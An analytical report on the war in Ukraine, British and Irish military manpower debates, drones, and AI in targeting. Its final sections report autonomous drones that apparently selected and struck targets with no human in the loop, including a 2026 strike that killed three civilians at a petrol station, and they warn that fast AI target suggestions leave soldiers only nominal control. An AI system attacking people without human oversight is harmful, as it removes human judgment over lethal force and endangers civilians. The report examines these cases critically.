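6. Close and destroy: tanks and armoured carriers bring up infantry, who clear the positions with grenades.
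7. Consolidate: fresh infantry take over and dig new positions, and the mines from the second phase help to block a counterattack.

The operation usually takes five to ten days and captures one sector. In Kursk, Ukrainian groups may have advanced 35 km into Russia in the first few days. Watling estimates that a single company attacking this way will probably need a battalion of drones, guns, jammers and other support.

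Counterattacks can work, at least on a small scale. RUSI's *The 745 miles at the heart of the war with Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine's better units counterattacked successfully at Kupiansk, in the north-east, and in the south. It is less clear whether Ukraine can teach these tactics to many more units. Halem notes that Ukraine's Joint Forces Commander helped coordinate the force at Kupiansk, even though it was apparently about the size of a large brigade. Halem takes this as a sign that few officers can plan large operations.

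### The front in 2026

Halem thinks "middlestrikes", which are drone attacks on command posts, jammers and drone crews some 30 to 50 km behind the front, might offer a way out of the deadlock. An army that launched enough of them together with an armoured attack could in principle break through. When he wrote, as the war neared its fifth year, Russia was better at these strikes, but he expected Ukraine to catch up.

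Ukraine seems to have done so. In May 2026, President Zelensky said that strikes at ranges of 20 km or more had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had moved depots and command posts from 60–80 km behind the front to 100 km or more.

The strikes probably helped to stall the Russian advance, but they have not restored large-scale movement. In October 2026, Russian forces took about 140 square kilometres and lost about 167, a net loss of about 27, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). Ukraine took about 30 times that net area in the first week at Kursk.

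Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite an Institute for the Study of War estimate that Russia gained a net total of just under 20 square kilometres in November. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, instead counts six consecutive Russian net losses up to 30 November. Analysts therefore disagree about which side was gaining ground, though the newsletter also judges it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in Donbas has run out of strength.

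Halem expects another problem even if Ukraine did open a gap. The drones that made the breakthrough possible would have to keep supporting the armoured vehicles as they advanced, and supplies would have to keep up. In Kursk, supplies depended on a single road.

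## Soldiers, drones and AI in British and Irish defence

In *The End of the All-Volunteer Force*, Bury (2024) argues that Britain should add a small number of carefully chosen conscripts to its professional forces. The article appeared in the RUSI Journal, online in December 2024 and in print the following February. Bury addressed it to the defence review the British government was then preparing.

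### Why Bury wants selective conscription

Bury thinks all the British services lack mass, the army most of all, just as threats to Britain are growing. He blames wider social, cultural and economic change. Young people understand and support the armed forces less than before, and are less motivated to join. According to the journal's page for Bury's article, nearly 160 experienced people left the forces in 2023 for every 100 who joined. The new recruits still needed training.

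He proposes a "hybrid" force in which professionals serve alongside selected conscripts, in both the regular forces and the reserves. He draws on the practice of other countries in Europe and beyond. *Competitive National Service*, an earlier RUSI paper, describes how such schemes work in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Service is mandatory by law, but the forces take so few people that places become competitive.

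A scheme like this adds mass slowly. If, for illustration, 700,000 people turned 18 each year and the forces took 1% of them for 12 months, only 7,000 extra people would be in uniform at any one time. But if each of them then stayed liable for call-up for ten years, the country would eventually have 70,000 reservists with some training.

Bury also wants conscription to make young people more familiar with the forces, make society more resilient, and produce the data and systems Britain would need to expand conscription quickly in a crisis. The state would already know whom it could call up and how to test and train them, so it could raise the 1% more easily. Preparing to expand is probably his best argument for conscription, because Ukraine sent poorly trained recruits into the 2023 counteroffensive, and a country that starts late may have to do the same.

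Bury knows the volunteer alternative well. His book *Mission Improbable* (2019), which grew out of his doctorate, examines the attempt to transform the part-time, volunteer Army Reserve. The University of Bath says that parts of this research went into British defence policy. He therefore has more expertise on this subject than on the fighting in Ukraine.

Young people's attitudes may not be the main obstacle. RUSI's *Without a Strong Volunteer Reserve, the UK Military Cannot Hope to Compete* points to more ordinary problems, such as delays in the admissions process, safety rules that make it harder to train and a recruitment system poorly suited to students. Britain could fix these without compelling anyone to serve. If they account for most of the shortfall, the case for conscription is much weaker.

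### The case against conscription

RUSI's *Conscription in the UK*, by Sidharth Kaushal and Paul O'Neill, came out earlier in 2024, so it isn't a reply to Bury. The head of the British Army had just said that an army of 120,000, including reserves, must be credible within three years, and some commentators took this as a call for conscription. Kaushal and O'Neill make several objections:

- The forces have cut their bases, accommodation and training capacity to match the number of recruits they expect. Training just 70 Ukrainian engineers at short notice meant cutting planned training for British regulars. A large intake of conscripts would at first make the existing army less ready.
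- Conscripts leave soon after they become useful. Technical skills and experienced sergeants and officers take many more years to develop than a short period of service allows.
- Taking young people out of work would hurt an economy with an ageing population, and a weaker economy can afford less defence.
- Voters who fear that they or their children will have to fight may turn against foreign commitments, as many Americans did during the Vietnam War.

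Kaushal and O'Neill also doubt that a war between NATO and Russia would need as many soldiers as the war in Ukraine, because NATO would have much stronger air and naval forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Republican Guard lost almost a quarter of its strength before it met any allied ground troops. But Iraq's air defences were far less sophisticated than Russia's, as they acknowledge. Their argument holds only if NATO wears down Russia's air defences early, which would depend heavily on American aircraft.

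Kaushal and O'Neill would rather expand the reserves. Britain's army reserve is less than 40% the size of its regular army, compared with 70% in Australia, 95% in Canada and 105% in the United States. They would also make more use of former regulars. About 9,000 people leave the army each year, and many can be called up for five or six years afterwards. If all of them could, the pool would be 45,000 to 54,000, more than twice the 20,000 extra soldiers needed to reach 120,000.

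That would be cheaper than training conscripts, but the volunteer reserve is also losing people faster than it recruits them, which is the problem Bury started from. Kaushal and O'Neill even suggest worrying less about keeping regulars, so that more people with military training return to civilian life. This works only if the army can replace the people who leave, and Bury doubts that it can.

The training objection is strongest against a big scheme introduced quickly, which Bury doesn't propose. A highly selective scheme could start with existing training capacity. But the fewer people Britain conscripts, the longer it must wait for the larger force that is supposed to justify conscription. Bury's plan therefore looks more convincing as preparation for a war in the 2030s than as a way to fix the shortages of the 2020s.

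Other critics think Britain is too different from the countries it would be copying. In RUSI's *How long Britain could really fight for if war broke out tomorrow* (2025), the analyst Ed Arnold says Sweden, Germany and France still have an institutional memory of military service, which Britain has lacked since the 1960s. Attempts to start a national conversation about it in Britain have mostly backfired. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Gen-Zers like me would think twice about fighting for our country* adds that countries with conscription tend to face a land threat. Britain doesn't, and might do better to spend its money on capabilities such as anti-submarine warfare and long-range weapons.

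The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed the milder step of voluntary military gap years for school leavers, as Tusa (2025) describes in *How Gen Z could be nudged into conscription*. Tusa also looks at schemes that reward volunteers with priority for jobs and housing.

### Bury and Murphy on Ireland

Ireland has the same shortage on a smaller scale. *No Time to Spare* (Bury and Murphy, 2025) reports that the Irish Defence Forces had 7,557 members in December 2024, or 78% of their official strength, and that the reserve was at 42%. The navy could usually deploy only one of its larger ships. According to press reports, none of its ships had a working main gun because the navy lacked qualified armourers. Bury and David Murphy, a military historian at Maynooth University, had made similar criticisms in 2023.

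They illustrate the danger with a fictional crisis in February 2029, when Europe is close to a major war with Russia. A suspicious cargo ship is moving over the data cables off Ireland's south coast and another is approaching cables off the west coast, so Ireland sends its only two working patrol vessels. Then a cargo plane from Moscow turns towards Shannon Airport and switches off its transponder, which identifies it to air traffic controllers. Ireland's new radar detects the plane, but the country has no fighter to intercept it.

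Bury and Murphy made these main recommendations in March 2025:

- Ireland should spend 1.5% of what they call "real GDP" on defence until at least 2030, up from about 0.7%. By their figures, that would be roughly €3.2 billion a year.
- It should adopt "Level of Ambition 3", the most demanding option from a 2022 government commission. This would mean 12 naval ships, a squadron of jet fighters at Shannon, a more mobile and better-armed army, and more helicopters for special forces.
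- Secondary schools should teach a compulsory course on citizenship, including its duties, the threats to Ireland and how to recognise disinformation.
- Ireland could build specialist reserve units around universities, as it did until the 1960s, and learn from the Gaelic Athletic Association, a sporting body that organised local relief after a destructive storm.

They expect the objection that Ireland has a policy of neutrality, which about 60% of Irish people support. They answer that international law requires a neutral state to make a reasonable effort to stop one side in a war from exploiting its territory against the other. They argue that Irish neutrality survived the Second World War partly because of distance and partly because British forces shielded the country.

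They mostly propose buying ships, aircraft and missiles, which makes sense for these threats. The small drones that dominate the front in Ukraine could not catch a cargo plane or patrol the Atlantic. But in their scenario, a fighter could only identify and escort the plane. Ministers would still have to decide whether to shoot down a civilian aircraft requesting an emergency landing.

Staffing is the more serious problem with the proposal. The navy can't find armourers for the ships it has, so it will struggle to crew 12, and a jet squadron would compete for some of the same technicians. The defence minister, Simon Harris, had already called the target of 11,500 personnel by 2028 "challenging". More money would help with pay, but Bury and Murphy note that earlier improvements to pay and conditions had not ended the crisis. The jets probably make sense only after recruitment recovers.

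### Can Britain replace soldiers with drones?

If Britain can't recruit enough soldiers, it could try to make each one more lethal. The 2025 defence review set out a "20-40-40" mix for the army: 20% crewed platforms such as tanks, 40% reusable uncrewed systems and 40% expendable weapons. The expendable weapons include shells, rockets and missiles as well as one-way attack drones, so drones would make up less than 80% of the mix.

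The mix would be a big change only if the percentages measure how much of the army's fighting each category does, rather than how many items it contains. Any army with a full ammunition store already has far more expendable items than tanks.

Britain is buying small drones, but far fewer than Ukraine. Cawley (2026), in *British Army spends £16 million on 1,000 small drones*, reported an order in September 2026 for British-built surveillance drones, including a 250-gram quadcopter. Ukraine makes 1,000 drones in under an hour, at the rate President Zelensky gave in July. The British drones cost an average of £16,000 each, many times the price of a basic FPV drone, although surveillance drones do a different job and are meant to return.

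Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, argued in 2025 that NATO armies should use drones to add to their traditional firepower rather than replace it. Like Fedirko and Watling, he attributed Ukraine's reliance on drones partly to scarcity. Russia has also spent years learning to counter drones, so a NATO army that depended on them would be attacking Russia where it has the most practice at defending itself, and giving up NATO's own advantage in aircraft and long-range weapons.

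The evidence from Ukraine mostly supports Bronk. Drones often damage dug-in guns without destroying them, and the assault method that Watling described also uses artillery and tanks. The 20-40-40 plan is compatible with Bronk's warning if Britain buys plenty of shells and missiles within the expendable 40%, but not if it uses cheap drones to save money on those weapons.

Drones still need pilots, technicians and people to bring up batteries and explosives, and they haven't fully made up for Ukraine's shortage of infantry. Bury's worry about mass therefore also applies to an army with many drones, though such an army might need a different mix of recruits.

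### Joined-up data and AI

Bury does not appear to have published a view on AI targeting, autonomous weapons or human control over them. Other analysts have, and their findings are relevant to what Britain should buy.

Noah Sylvia found in RUSI's study of digitalised warfare that joined-up data has helped Ukraine more than AI has. To see why this is plausible, suppose it takes two minutes to recognise a gun in drone video, 20 minutes to pass its position to someone who can attack it and eight minutes for the weapon to arrive. AI that recognised the gun instantly would save two of those 30 minutes, while a shared live map that let the position be passed on in five minutes would save 15.

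Britain plans to build both into a "digital targeting web", which would connect sensors to weapons and use AI to suggest targets. Sylvia's finding implies that most of the early benefit will come from the connections. But once information moves fast, human approval becomes the slow step. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* warns that soldiers may have only minutes, or even seconds, to judge whether a suggested target is appropriate. The law of war requires them to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and someone who approves suggestions too fast to check them has only nominal control.

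### Homing in on a target and choosing one

People use "autonomous" for two quite different abilities. In terminal homing, a human picks the target and the drone finishes the flight:

1. The pilot finds a vehicle in the drone's video and marks it.
2. Software on the drone stores the vehicle's appearance and looks for the best match in each new frame.
3. The drone steers to keep the match in the centre of the picture until it hits, even if jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

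In autonomous target selection, a human chooses at most an area and a type of target. The drone searches the area, and its software compares the camera images with the kinds of object it has been trained to recognise. If an object matches closely enough, the drone attacks it without anyone having looked at that particular vehicle or person and decided to strike.

A homing drone may lose its target or drift onto something next to it, while a drone that selects its own targets can accurately hit the wrong thing. How often that happens depends on where the drone is. For example, software might correctly flag 95% of military trucks and wrongly flag 5% of civilian ones. Near the front, with ten military trucks and one civilian truck, fewer than 1% of the flagged trucks would be civilian on average. In a city with ten military trucks and 100 civilian ones, about a third would be.

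### The evidence from 2026

Homing is already common. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that strikes planned by humans have often used AI in the final stage. The Ukrainian pilots who preferred steering by video in 2025 were comparing it with this kind of system.

There is much less evidence for autonomous selection. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested it in battle two years earlier. According to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the test as a one-off in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut.

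Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, gave this account to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the drones' autonomous setting was called "Terminator Mode". Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the victims were judged to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

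Tom's Hardware calls this the most compelling evidence so far that an AI has killed people at its own discretion, but it rests on the account of one man, who makes drones. Pictures taken afterwards can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not necessarily what hit them, because many other weapons were in use in the area. The test probably happened, since a manufacturer has little reason to invent such a modest result. The test provides almost no evidence of how reliably the drones distinguished soldiers from other people, because their instructions were to attack everything.

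In the second case, Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT a fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. According to Semafor, experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

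This is better evidence than the Bakhmut test because investigators had the hardware. The missing antennas strongly suggest that nobody was steering the drone. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable wouldn't need antennas either, but investigators would presumably have noticed the spool. The drone still may not have chosen the petrol station itself. Someone could have loaded the station's location or picture before launch, with the computer and camera only guiding the drone there. To settle this, investigators would need to recover the software and find out what it was programmed to detect.

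McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Jamming is one such incentive, because a drone that needs no pilot can keep working without a radio link. Homing reduces this incentive, but only if the pilot can keep the link long enough to find a target. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming but have a limited range. The temptation to let drones choose their own targets is therefore likely to be greatest on longer flights, including those to cities behind the front, where more civilians could be hit by mistake.
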